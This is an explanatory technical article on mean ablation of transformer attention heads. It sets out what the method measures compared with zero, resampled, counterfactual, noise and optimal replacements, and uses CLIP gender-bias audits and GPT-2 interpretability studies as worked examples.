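# Mean ablation of attention heads: what it tests, and why it is not a debiasing method

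## Attention heads, ablation and biased predictions

Mean ablation is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network affect its predictions. It applies to transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image classifiers. A researcher replaces the output of one small component, an attention head, with the average of that head's outputs over a collection of inputs, then checks whether the predictions change. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computations trained networks perform. Fairness researchers also use it to look for where in a network a demographic bias arises, which they can't determine by measuring only the final predictions.

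### What a head adds to the residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens (word fragments in text, small square patches in images) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own.

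Interpretability researchers mostly describe this process using the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running sum called the residual stream. Every head and every MLP reads the stream, computes a vector from it, and adds that vector back in. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

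A head computes its contribution in three steps. It multiplies the stream vector $x_j$ of each token by a value matrix $W_V$, which gives a shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. For each token $i$ it then takes a weighted average of these value vectors, using attention weights $A_{ij}$. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. In one line, the head's output at token $i$ is

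$$o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

The head computes its attention weights by comparing tokens. It takes the dot product of a query vector $W_Q x_i$ and a key vector $W_K x_j$, divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector), and passes the resulting scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Training sets the four matrices, which are then the same for every input, so the head's output varies only through the weights $A_{ij}$ and the vectors $x_j$.

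In the formula, the attention weights determine which tokens the head draws on, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it takes from them and what it writes. A heatmap of attention weights therefore shows only which tokens the head draws on.

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as joining its heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding up the outputs gives exactly the same answer. In ablation, a researcher can therefore replace one head's vector with another without changing the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

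The same additivity carries through to the end of the network. In a vision transformer, the image version of the architecture, an extra "class token" travels alongside the patches, and its final vector serves as the summary of the whole image. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote that summary as a sum:

$$M(I) = P z^0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c^{l,h}(I) + \sum_{l} m^{l}(I).$$

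Here $I$ is the image, $z^0$ is the class token's starting vector, and $P$ is a matrix that projects the stream into the space where the model makes its comparisons. $c^{l,h}(I)$ is the projected output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at the class token, and $m^l(I)$ is the projected output of that layer's MLP. The mid-sized model ViT-L-14 has 24 layers of 16 heads, so the double sum has 384 terms.

Many of these models rescale the final vector before projecting it, by an amount that depends on the whole sum, so the terms are not strictly independent. Gandelsman and colleagues record the scale during the forward pass (one run of the model on one input) and fold it into $P$. The decomposition is then exact for the image as the model processed it, but it treats the scale as constant if someone later changes a term. Each term also records only what a component added to the sum, and a late head may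 have added it because of what an early head added. For this reason, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which ranks the heads of language models by such contributions, does not assume that the contributions add up to the effect of intervening on those heads.

### Ablation, and two ways to measure its effect

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its value during a forward pass and comparing the model's predictions with and without the replacement. The learned parameters don't change. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, multiplies each component's output by a gate of one or zero just before the output enters the residual stream. The comparison can use any measure the researcher cares about, such as the score of the correct answer, the predicted label, or accuracy over a test set.

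An attention map can suggest what a head does, but learning whether the model depends on that head requires intervening on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the studies that moved the field away from relying on attention patterns. Some found that very different patterns could produce identical predictions. Others found that heads with high average attention weights were often dispensable, while less conspicuous ones were critical.

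Ablating attention heads can also improve a model's performance. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) disabled small groups of heads that had become active when a language model was learning to reason. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to four more correct answers and deserves some caution.

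Park and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero. Mean ablation uses a different replacement value (and there are others still). The researcher runs the model on a reference dataset of $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, averages the head's output over them, and inserts that average on every input:

$$\bar{c}^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c^{l,h}(x_n), \qquad c^{l,h}(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \bar{c}^{\,l,h}.$$

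Mean ablation makes the head contribute the same vector for every input. It removes the difference $c^{l,h}(x) - \bar{c}^{\,l,h}$, the input-specific part of the head's output.

The replacement can influence the prediction by more than one route. The head's vector goes straight into the final sum, and later components also read it and respond to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow the vocabulary of causal inference to keep these routes apart. The total effect is the change in the model's output when the head's value changes and everything after it recomputes. The direct effect is the change when the head's value changes but every other component keeps the output it had in the original run. If $y$ is the score of interest and $R$ stands for all the other components, with original values $R(x)$, then

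$$\text{total} = y(x \mid c = \bar{c}) - y(x), \qquad \text{direct} = y(x \mid c = \bar{c},\, R = R(x)) - y(x).$$

Measuring the direct effect takes little compute. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes subtracting the head's output from the residual stream at the very end of the model and adding the replacement. Measuring the total effect requires running the later layers again. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, because later layers partly made up for the ablated layer. One might expect it to be larger, since removing an input should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

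Gandelsman and colleagues used direct effects to find out which parts of the vision transformer produce the image summary. They replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs in ViT-L-14 at once with their means over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to the attention layers made little difference until they reached the last four, where accuracy dropped steeply. That is why audits of these models tend to concentrate on late heads. The early layers still matter because they help compute the late heads' inputs, which don't change when only direct contributions are replaced.

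### How CLIP classifies an image

The model in these experiments is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training on batches of captioned images adjusts the encoders so that each image's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from the vectors of the other captions in the batch.

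A model trained this way can sort images into categories that nobody trained it to recognise, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", and the text encoder turns each one into a vector $t_y$. CLIP then encodes the image and picks the category whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector, meaning the smallest angle between the two:

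$$\text{prediction} = \arg\max_y \frac{\langle M(I), t_y\rangle}{\lVert M(I)\rVert\,\lVert t_y\rVert}.$$

The text vectors act as the weights of a classifier specified in English. If they all have length one, the score for each category is the inner product $\langle M(I), t_y\rangle$ divided by the length of the image vector. That length is the same for every category, so the predicted category is the one with the largest inner product.

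This makes CLIP unusually convenient for studying heads. Because $M(I)$ is a sum, each inner product is a sum as well, and every head has its own term $\langle c^{l,h}(I), t_y\rangle$ in the score for "nurse" and in the score for "doctor". The direct effect of mean ablation is then simple arithmetic. Suppose CLIP prefers "nurse" to "doctor" for some image by a margin of $\langle M(I),\, t_{\text{nurse}} - t_{\text{doctor}}\rangle$. Mean-ablating one head, with the final scale held constant, lowers that margin by

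$$\langle c^{l,h}(I) - \bar{c}^{\,l,h},\; t_{\text{nurse}} - t_{\text{doctor}}\rangle .$$

"Doctor" overtakes "nurse" if this quantity exceeds the margin. Ablating a head that pushes an image strongly towards "nurse" can therefore leave the label unchanged if other components push the same way. Ablating a head with a tiny contribution can also change the label when the margin is small.

### What counts as a biased prediction

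In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had CLIP sort photographs of people into 42 occupations. CLIP labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors.

The difference of 38.8 percentage points is a group gap, meaning a difference between demographic groups in a model's scores or error rates on inputs with the same correct answer. If the comparison covered all the women and men in the dataset, a larger share of the women might be labelled "nurse" only because more of them were nurses. Comparing only doctors removes that explanation. Pictures of male and female doctors may still differ in clothing or setting, though, and the figure alone doesn't separate the effect of those cues from that of gender itself.

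A group gap also differs from an error rate. CLIP recognised only 37.2% of the male doctors and 13.4% of the female doctors, so it did poorly on both. If it had labelled 78.2% of the men as nurses too, this gap would have disappeared, but the model would have been worse.

To get one figure for many occupations, researchers have to combine the gaps somehow. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, take the difference in accuracy between men and women within each occupation, drop the sign, and average:

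$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} \bigl|\,\text{Acc}(o \mid \text{male}) - \text{Acc}(o \mid \text{female})\,\bigr| .$$

Dropping the sign stops an occupation where the model favours men from cancelling one where it favours women.

Both groups of researchers mean-ablate heads in CLIP, but for different reasons. Yeo and colleagues do it as part of a debiasing method meant to shrink group gaps while keeping the model useful. Yasser and colleagues do it to check whether the heads they suspect really carry gender or age information that affects the predictions, and they say explicitly that they are not proposing it as a debiasing method. Whether a head carries input-specific information that the model uses is a separate question from whether silencing it makes the model fair. The two are easy to confuse because a head that passes the check looks like an obvious one to switch off.

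## What replacing a head's output with its mean tests

A head's output on any input $x$ is its mean over the reference dataset plus the input-specific part, $\delta(x)$:

$$c(x) = \bar{c} + \delta(x).$$

The input-specific part, $\delta(x)$, averages to zero over the reference dataset. Park and colleagues use this split to explain what their experiments measured. Their method, zero ablation, sets the head's output to zero and so removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

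The distinction matters because later layers may depend on the constant part. During training, the head adds something close to $\bar{c}$ to every input, and the later layers adjust to it. Interpretability researchers call such a constant a bias term, which is unrelated to demographic bias. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, switched from zero to mean ablation for this reason when they studied GPT-2 small, an early language model. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value, and that removing an offset other components rely on can disrupt the model whatever the head does. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy. Some heads in GPT-2 small copy a name from earlier in a sentence. Mean-ablating such a head removes the information about which name it is copying, but preserves the fact that it is writing a name.

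### How far each ablation moves a linear readout

The split becomes more precise if the quantity of interest is linear in the head's output. CLIP's preference for "nurse" over "doctor" is linear in this way if only the head's direct contribution changes and the final scale stays fixed. In the linear case, the head adds the number $s(x) = \langle c(x), w\rangle$ to the readout, where $w$ is a fixed vector (in CLIP, $t_{\text{nurse}} - t_{\text{doctor}}$). Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $s$ over the reference dataset.

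Suppose a researcher replaces the head's output with a constant vector that contributes $a$ to the readout. The readout changes by $a - s(x)$, which equals $(a - \mu) + (\mu - s(x))$. Squaring this and averaging over the dataset gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a - s(x))^2\bigr] = (a-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

because $\mu - s(x)$ averages to zero and the cross term disappears. Zero ablation sets $a = 0$, so its average squared change is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Mean ablation sets $a = \mu$, which leaves only $\sigma^2$.

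Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a randomly drawn input $x'$. The readout then changes by $s(x') - s(x)$. Since the two inputs are independent, the variances add, and the average squared change is $2\sigma^2$.

These measures can rank the same components differently, as three imaginary heads show. Each head writes a single number, and a head with two possible values writes each one half the time.

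| Head's output | Mean | Variance | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 4 | 5 | 1 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last three columns give the average squared change in the readout. For the head that writes 6 or 4, zero ablation changes the readout by 6 or 4, so the average squared change is (36 + 16)/2 = 26. Resampling draws the same value half the time, leaving the readout unchanged, and otherwise changes it by 2, so the average squared change is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

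Zero ablation makes the head that always writes 5 look 25 times as important as the head that writes 1 or −1, although the first head carries no information about the input. It may still affect many labels. If it adds 5 to CLIP's margin for "nurse" on every photograph, removing it turns every "nurse" with a margin below 5 into a "doctor". Mean ablation leaves this offset in place because it is the same for every photograph.

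*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) applies the same two replacements to a small number of unusually large values inside language models, which are a real candidate for an "always 5" component. Setting these values to zero tests whether the model depends on them at all, while setting them to their means tests whether it depends on their small variations from one text to the next. If perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rises sharply with zeros but doesn't change with means, the values act as bias terms.

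Mean ablation doesn't change the average of a linear readout over the reference dataset, because increases on some inputs cancel decreases on others. The average change in the margin is therefore zero for every head. Squared changes, absolute changes and counts of changed labels don't cancel this way. $\sigma^2$ includes only variation along $w$, so a head's output can vary greatly between images in directions perpendicular to $w$ without affecting this readout.

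The factor of two for resampling arises because removing the head's real value adds $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared change, and substituting a value from another input adds another $\sigma^2$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. They give the example of a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. The classifier should give each label a probability of one half if it loses that component's information, but it becomes certain of the wrong label if it receives the component's value from the other input. Under the logarithmic loss commonly used to train classifiers, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, in the first case and infinite in the second. The factor of two therefore holds for squared changes in a linear readout, but other measures can penalise spoofing far more heavily.

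### Input-specific relative to which inputs?

Both $\bar{c}$ and $\delta(x)$ depend on the reference dataset. Consider a head that writes 5 on English text and 0 on French text. On a dataset of only English text, its output is constant, so mean ablation has no effect. On an even mixture of the two languages, its mean output is 2.5, so mean ablation changes the output by 2.5 on every input, and the average squared change is 6.25. Testing the head only on English text therefore can't show that it ignores its input.

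Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Some heads detect that a name has been repeated, and the model uses this signal to rule out that name. Every sentence in the dataset repeats a name, so a head's mean output over that dataset would preserve the signal that a repetition has occurred.

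They therefore averaged over altered sentences with three unrelated names. Because these sentences have no repeated name, the ablation could remove information about the repetition, even though a name repeats in every test sentence. They also computed a separate mean for each sentence template, because the same position might hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, and they wanted the ablation to keep that grammatical information.

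The earlier formula covers this case too. If the head's contribution has mean $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{test}}$ on the inputs where the researcher measures the effect, and mean $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ on the reference dataset, the average squared change is

$$(\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_{\text{test}})^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{test}}.$$

The first term is zero only when the two means are equal. In their audit of CLIP, Yasser and colleagues average over every image in their evaluation set, and they describe mean ablation as neutralising a head's input-specific contribution while preserving its average effect. That is accurate for the set as a whole, but for the photographs of doctors, the ablation also replaces what the head typically adds for doctors with its average over all the images. A change in the doctors' labels could come from that replacement or from the loss of the head's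 input-specific contribution.

The proportions of the reference dataset matter as well. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a convenient way to see how. They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the asserted fact, and intervened on single components of language models whose activations are plain numbers. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a component's activations $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ on the two statements, and let $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing $a(x)$ with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

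$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the other member of the pair, and a dose of 0 puts it midway between those two values. Doses above 1 or below −1 push it outside the range between them.

Suppose the head writes 6 for photographs of men and 4 for matched photographs of women. If the reference dataset has equal numbers of each, the mean is 5 and every photograph gets a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives men a dose of −5 and women a dose of 5, so it makes the women's signal five times as strong and reverses the men's. If the dataset instead has nine men for every woman, the mean rises to 5.8, which is a dose of 0.8 for men and −0.8 for women. The head still stops distinguishing the two groups, since every photograph now gets 5.8. But the men's photographs keep four-fifths of their original signal, while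 the women's get a value close to the one the head normally writes for men.

Balancing the dataset makes mean ablation neutral only on average. Ahmad and colleagues point out that individual pairs can still get large doses, because the dose formula divides by the difference between the head's two outputs for that pair. If a head writes 5.3 and 5.1 on two matched photographs and the mean is 5, the doses are −2 and 2. The absolute changes are small (0.3 and 0.1), so the large doses matter mostly to researchers interpreting results pair by pair.

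### When the mean is the best constant

In the formula $(a-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$, the variance $\sigma^2$ is the same whichever constant $a$ the researcher inserts, and $(a-\mu)^2$ is smallest at $a = \mu$. So for a fixed linear readout, no constant produces a smaller average squared change in the predictions over the reference dataset than the mean does. The best argument for mean ablation is that any constant removes all the information the head carries about the input, and the mean does so with no additional damage.

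Li and Janson give a more general condition. They let the model's output be $M(x)\,a + b(x)$ when the component has the value $a$, so that the rest of the model can vary with the input, and require the matrix $M(x)$ to be statistically independent of the component's normal value $c(x)$. Writing $S$ for the average of $M(x)^\top M(x)$, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert M(x)\,(a - c(x))\bigr\rVert^2 = (a-\bar{c})^\top S\,(a-\bar{c}) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(x)^\top S\,\delta(x)\bigr].$$

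Only the first term depends on $a$. It can't be negative, and it is zero when $a = \bar{c}$.

The independence condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose a later component uses the output of the 6-or-4 head only when that output is 6, and multiplies it by zero otherwise. Inserting 6 everywhere would change nothing, but inserting the mean, 5, would change the readout on half the inputs. In a transformer, the same input determines both a head's output and how later layers use it, so some dependence is likely whenever the researcher measures a total effect. Direct effects in CLIP come much closer to satisfying the condition, because the text vectors are fixed and only the final scale varies with the image.

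Linearity fails in a more damaging way if the model uses only the square of the output from the head that writes 1 or −1. The square is 1 on every input, so the sign doesn't affect the readout. The mean of the head's outputs is 0, a value the head never writes, so mean ablation changes the readout from 1 to 0 on every input. A researcher who expected the linear case would conclude that the head supplies important information about each input. Resample ablation, or replacing the output with a constant 1 or −1, would change nothing because both values have the same square.

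If the head writes $k$ or $-k$ instead, the error under mean ablation is $k^2$, which grows without limit as $k$ increases, while the best constant still causes no error. Li and Janson therefore warn that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute in a nonlinear model, and propose searching directly for the least damaging constant.

Transformers can easily produce such readouts. An MLP needs only two neurons to compute an absolute value, one that responds when the head's output is positive and one that responds when it is negative. The sum of the two neurons is 1 for both of the head's real outputs and 0 for the mean of those outputs.

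Kadem and Zheng repeat the usual justification for mean ablation, that it lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation. This is reasonable for the head that writes 6 or 4, because 5 is much closer to the real values than 0 is. It doesn't hold for the head that writes 1 or −1, because its mean is 0, which makes mean ablation the same as zero ablation. Real heads write vectors, which may form separate clusters with nothing in between. The average of the vectors for a hundred different names is probably not a vector the model would produce for any name.

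Unchanged predictions are therefore easier to interpret than changed ones. If predictions stay the same, a constant was good enough for those inputs, at least while the rest of the network could supply the same information or make up for the loss. If they change, the model may have needed the part of the head's output that varies with the input, or it may have reacted to an unusual value. Repeating the ablation with values the head actually produces can help separate these explanations, as resampling does in the squared example.

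### How much change is enough?

Even with a linear readout and a well-chosen reference dataset, $\sigma^2$ is measured in some unit, and the researcher has to decide whether it is small. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, had to decide this for a model they had trained themselves, which had three layers of eight heads. It was trained to continue sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. The multiplier and the added vector differed between sequences, so the model had to infer them from the earlier terms. Its mean squared error was 0.0001.

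The heads in the middle layer, which Bhargav and Gu call the first layer because they count from zero, made almost no direct contribution to the predictions. To test whether these heads were useful, Bhargav and Gu replaced the heads' outputs with means over 1,000 samples, and the error rose to 0.0002. They considered this very close to the original error and concluded that the heads' outputs don't depend significantly on their inputs and that these heads are less useful than the others.

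But the reported error doubled, from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. Bhargav and Gu scaled each sequence so that its longest vector had a length between 1 and 2. Each vector has 40 entries, so the average squared entry of the longest one is between 0.025 and 0.1. If the reported error is also an average over entries, 0.0002 is less than 1% of that, and the ablated model still predicts such vectors well. Relative to the precision that the model had reached, however, the heads look important, since removing their input-specific parts doubled the error. Because the errors are rounded, the true change could be anything from almost no increase to a fivefold one. Mean-ablating the other two layers in the same way, and reporting more digits, would make it much clearer whether the middle layer is unusual.

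The experiment also can't support the conclusion that the outputs hardly depend on the inputs. Mean ablation measures how much the predictions depend on the variation in a head's output. If the output varied a great deal, but only in directions that no later component uses, ablating the head would not change the error. A researcher can measure how much the output varies by computing its variance over the 1,000 samples, without ablating anything. Bhargav and Gu also observe that the matrix $W_O W_V$ of one of these heads appears to write in only a single direction, which they take as a sign that the head acts as a bias term. But a head that writes in only one direction can still write a different amount along it for each input.

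## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resampled, counterfactual or optimal

A researcher who ablates a head has to replace its output with something. The options come from work with different aims, such as shrinking translation models, tracing gender bias and finding where a model stores facts. Several are older than transformers. As Li and Janson note, researchers first used them on a model's inputs: Breiman replaced input variables with randomly drawn values in 2001, and Zeiler and Fergus replaced parts of images with averages in 2013.

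Each replacement value suits a different question about the head, so two of them can give opposite results for the same head even when both experiments are done correctly.

### Zero: can the model do without the head?

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested how many of its heads a trained transformer needs by setting the outputs of some heads to zero. In a model that translates English into French, they removed, one at a time, the 96 heads in the six layers that read the English sentence. Only eight removals significantly changed the BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, and four of those raised it. (At their 1% significance threshold, about one of the 96 tests would pass by chance.) They concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model. When they removed many heads together, they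 could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of those in the language model BERT, before performance noticeably suffered. Beyond that, it fell sharply.

Zero is the natural replacement value for compression, because a deleted head writes nothing. Deleting half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster. But an engineer could also delete a head and keep its mean, since storing and adding a constant vector takes almost no memory or computation. Some of the pruning methods that Li and Janson review similarly leave a trained constant in place of the removed component. Zero ablation measures how much worse the model performs when it loses everything the head writes, including the constant offset that a compressed model could keep.

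### Counterfactual values: does the head carry this feature?

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a narrower question about gender in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They borrowed mediation analysis from medical statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect on the disease that runs through the aspirin from the part that doesn't. Vig and colleagues treated an edit to a prompt as the drug and a component of the model as the aspirin.

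In their main example, a version of GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept the "nurse" prompt and gave that neuron the value it has on the "man" prompt. They call the result an indirect effect, because the edit reaches the prediction through the neuron. McGrath and colleagues would call it the neuron's total effect, because the model recomputes everything after the neuron.

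For attention heads they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A likely continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The intervention gave a head the attention weights it has when "she" is changed to "he". In GPT-2 small, swapping the attention weights of 10 heads had as large an effect as swapping those of all 144. The first six heads they selected were all in two middle layers.

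This work is a precursor to mean ablation in studies of bias, but Vig and colleagues inserted values from one edited prompt rather than an average over a dataset. For heads, they changed only the attention weights $A_{ij}$ in the output formula $o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$ and left the vectors $x_j$ as they were. A head that attends to the pronoun equally strongly in both sentences and copies its gender into the residual stream would therefore show no effect in their test, though replacing the head's whole output would reveal one.

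Replacing a head's whole output with its value on a matched input is usually called counterfactual ablation. Its advantage is that the inserted value is real and mostly fits the rest of the input. Li and Janson think it may be the best of the earlier measures of importance where researchers can construct good pairs, but such pairs are hard to construct. In text, the two prompts should match token by token apart from the feature under study. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" don't meet this requirement, because the extra word shifts every later token by one position. Photographs are harder still to pair, since an ordinary dataset has no second picture of the same doctor in the same room with only the gender changed.

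Counterfactual ablation preserves whatever information the two inputs share. If a head encodes both gender and clothing, and the matched photographs show the same white coat, the replacement value still encodes the coat. A null result therefore rules out an effect only for the feature that differs between the inputs.

### Noise: how much disturbance can the prediction tolerate?

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used random noise to locate stored facts in GPT models. Li and Janson describe the procedure with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Adding noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" makes the answer "Paris" less likely. The researcher then restores the original values of a few components at a time to see which make "Paris" more likely again.

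Adding noise is a crude way to remove information, because part of the original value remains. Li and Janson repeated the procedure on GPT-2 XL and compared noise with a constant optimised for the purpose. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%. With the constant, it was also clearer where the information travels. Restoring a block of five attention layers recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, but only up to 20.2% with noise.

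Another problem with adding noise directly to a head's output is that, in a linear readout, the prediction moves by exactly the amount of noise that reaches it, whatever the head was writing, so a head that always writes 5 gets the same score as a head that distinguishes every input. The result also depends on the scale of the noise. If the head's values are much larger than the noise, the test may show no effect even for a head the model depends on.

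### The mean and the random draw

Li and Janson trace the use of means for internal components to Ghorbani and Zou (2020), who averaged over their model's training data. Replacing a head's output with its mean tests whether predictions depend on how that output varies across a dataset. Wang and colleagues (2022) combined mean and counterfactual replacement by averaging over altered sentences. Their replacement value is still a constant, but it comes from inputs without the feature under study.

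In *Causal Scrubbing* (December 2022), the AI safety group Redwood Research argues for replacing a component's value with its value on another input, drawn at random. This tests whether the component "doesn't matter" in a specific sense. The model may depend on general properties of the component's values, such as their usual size, but the values carry nothing relevant about the particular input. Over many random draws, the component produces the same range of values as before, but they are no longer connected to the current input. Redwood Research considers this claim more useful than the literal one that nothing uses the component's output, which hardly any component would satisfy because even absurdly large values would have to do no harm.

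The method can also test more specific explanations. Suppose a researcher thinks a component of a small model checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. The check gives the same result for (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, the component's value on one list should work equally well for the other. Swapping values only between inputs with the same result tests whether the component's output matters for any other reason. Mean ablation has no direct equivalent, although using a separate mean for each group of inputs comes close.

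### Deletion, spoofing and the best constant

Li and Janson divide the harm from a replacement value into deletion, which loses information, and spoofing, which introduces misleading information. Spoofing takes two forms. The value may suit a different input, so that the model responds as if it had received that input, or it may conflict with the information from other components, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

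A value drawn at random from a head's outputs on other inputs is normal for that head. But heads and neurons all respond to the same input, and Li and Janson point out that the other components usually come close to determining the value of any one of them. Almost any replacement, including a real value from another input, therefore produces an abnormal combination, which weakens the argument that random draws keep a model within its normal range. Whether this does harm depends on how later layers use the value.

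Their example of a classifier with two possible inputs gave an infinite loss under spoofing because the classifier was certain. A less extreme version shows what to expect in practice. Suppose the classifier gives the right label a probability of 99%, and one component supplies the log-odds, 4.6 for one input and −4.6 for the other. The mean is 0, which makes the two labels equally likely. The damage, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the extra logarithmic loss from using the ablated prediction in place of the original), is 0.64. A random draw picks the correct value half the time and does no damage. Otherwise, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 99% and the damage is 4.50, so the average is 2.25. Resampling appears three and a half times as harmful as mean ablation, although neither replacement gives the classifier any information about its input.

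This leads to Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least damage. Let $M(x, a)$ be the model's prediction on input $x$ when the component has the value $a$, let $M(x)$ be the original prediction, and let $\mathcal{L}$ measure the difference between them. The average damage from inserting the constant $a$ is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x,a),\, M(x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

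and the optimal constant $a^*$ is the one that makes $g$ smallest. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do better, even a random one. Suppose a researcher draws the replacement $A$ independently of $x$. Knowing $A$ then reveals nothing about $x$, so the average damage for any particular value $a$ is still $g(a)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,A}\bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x,A),\, M(x)\bigr)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[g(A)\bigr] \;\ge\; g(a^*).$$

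The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the smallest value that could go into it. The proof covers zero and mean ablation, where $A$ is constant, and resampling, where $A$ varies. It doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or added noise, because their replacement values depend on $x$.

The constant $a^*$ carries no information about the input, so if another input-independent method does more damage than $g(a^*)$, lost information can't explain the difference. Li and Janson attribute all of that difference to spoofing.

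There is no formula for the optimal constant $a^*$, so the search starts from the mean and uses gradient descent, which may not find the true minimum. Even the best constant may mislead the model somewhat, and it may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. Like the mean, it depends on the make-up of the dataset.

### How far apart are the methods in practice?

Li and Janson compared six replacements on GPT-2 small, using Wang and colleagues' task of predicting who receives a drink or a gift. They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately and measured the damage by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

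| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over altered sentences | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual value | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

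For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did a third as much damage as replacing it with the mean. By Li and Janson's reasoning, about two-thirds of what mean ablation measured there was spoofing. Mean ablation still did much less damage than zero ablation or resampling. The figures also suggest that, for a typical component, resampling did nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation, as one would expect from a linear readout, since Kullback–Leibler divergence behaves much like a squared change when the change is small.

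The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. Mean and resample ablation were practically tied at 0.825 and 0.828, so on this task neither was better at finding the components that counterfactual ablation identifies. Zero ablation did much worse. Optimal ablation agreed best, but counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because it can also give the model misleading information, in this case about people whose names weren't in the sentence. The optimal constant did 88.9% as much damage as the counterfactual value for the median component but only about an eighth as much on average, so the counterfactual value must have been far more harmful for a minority of components.

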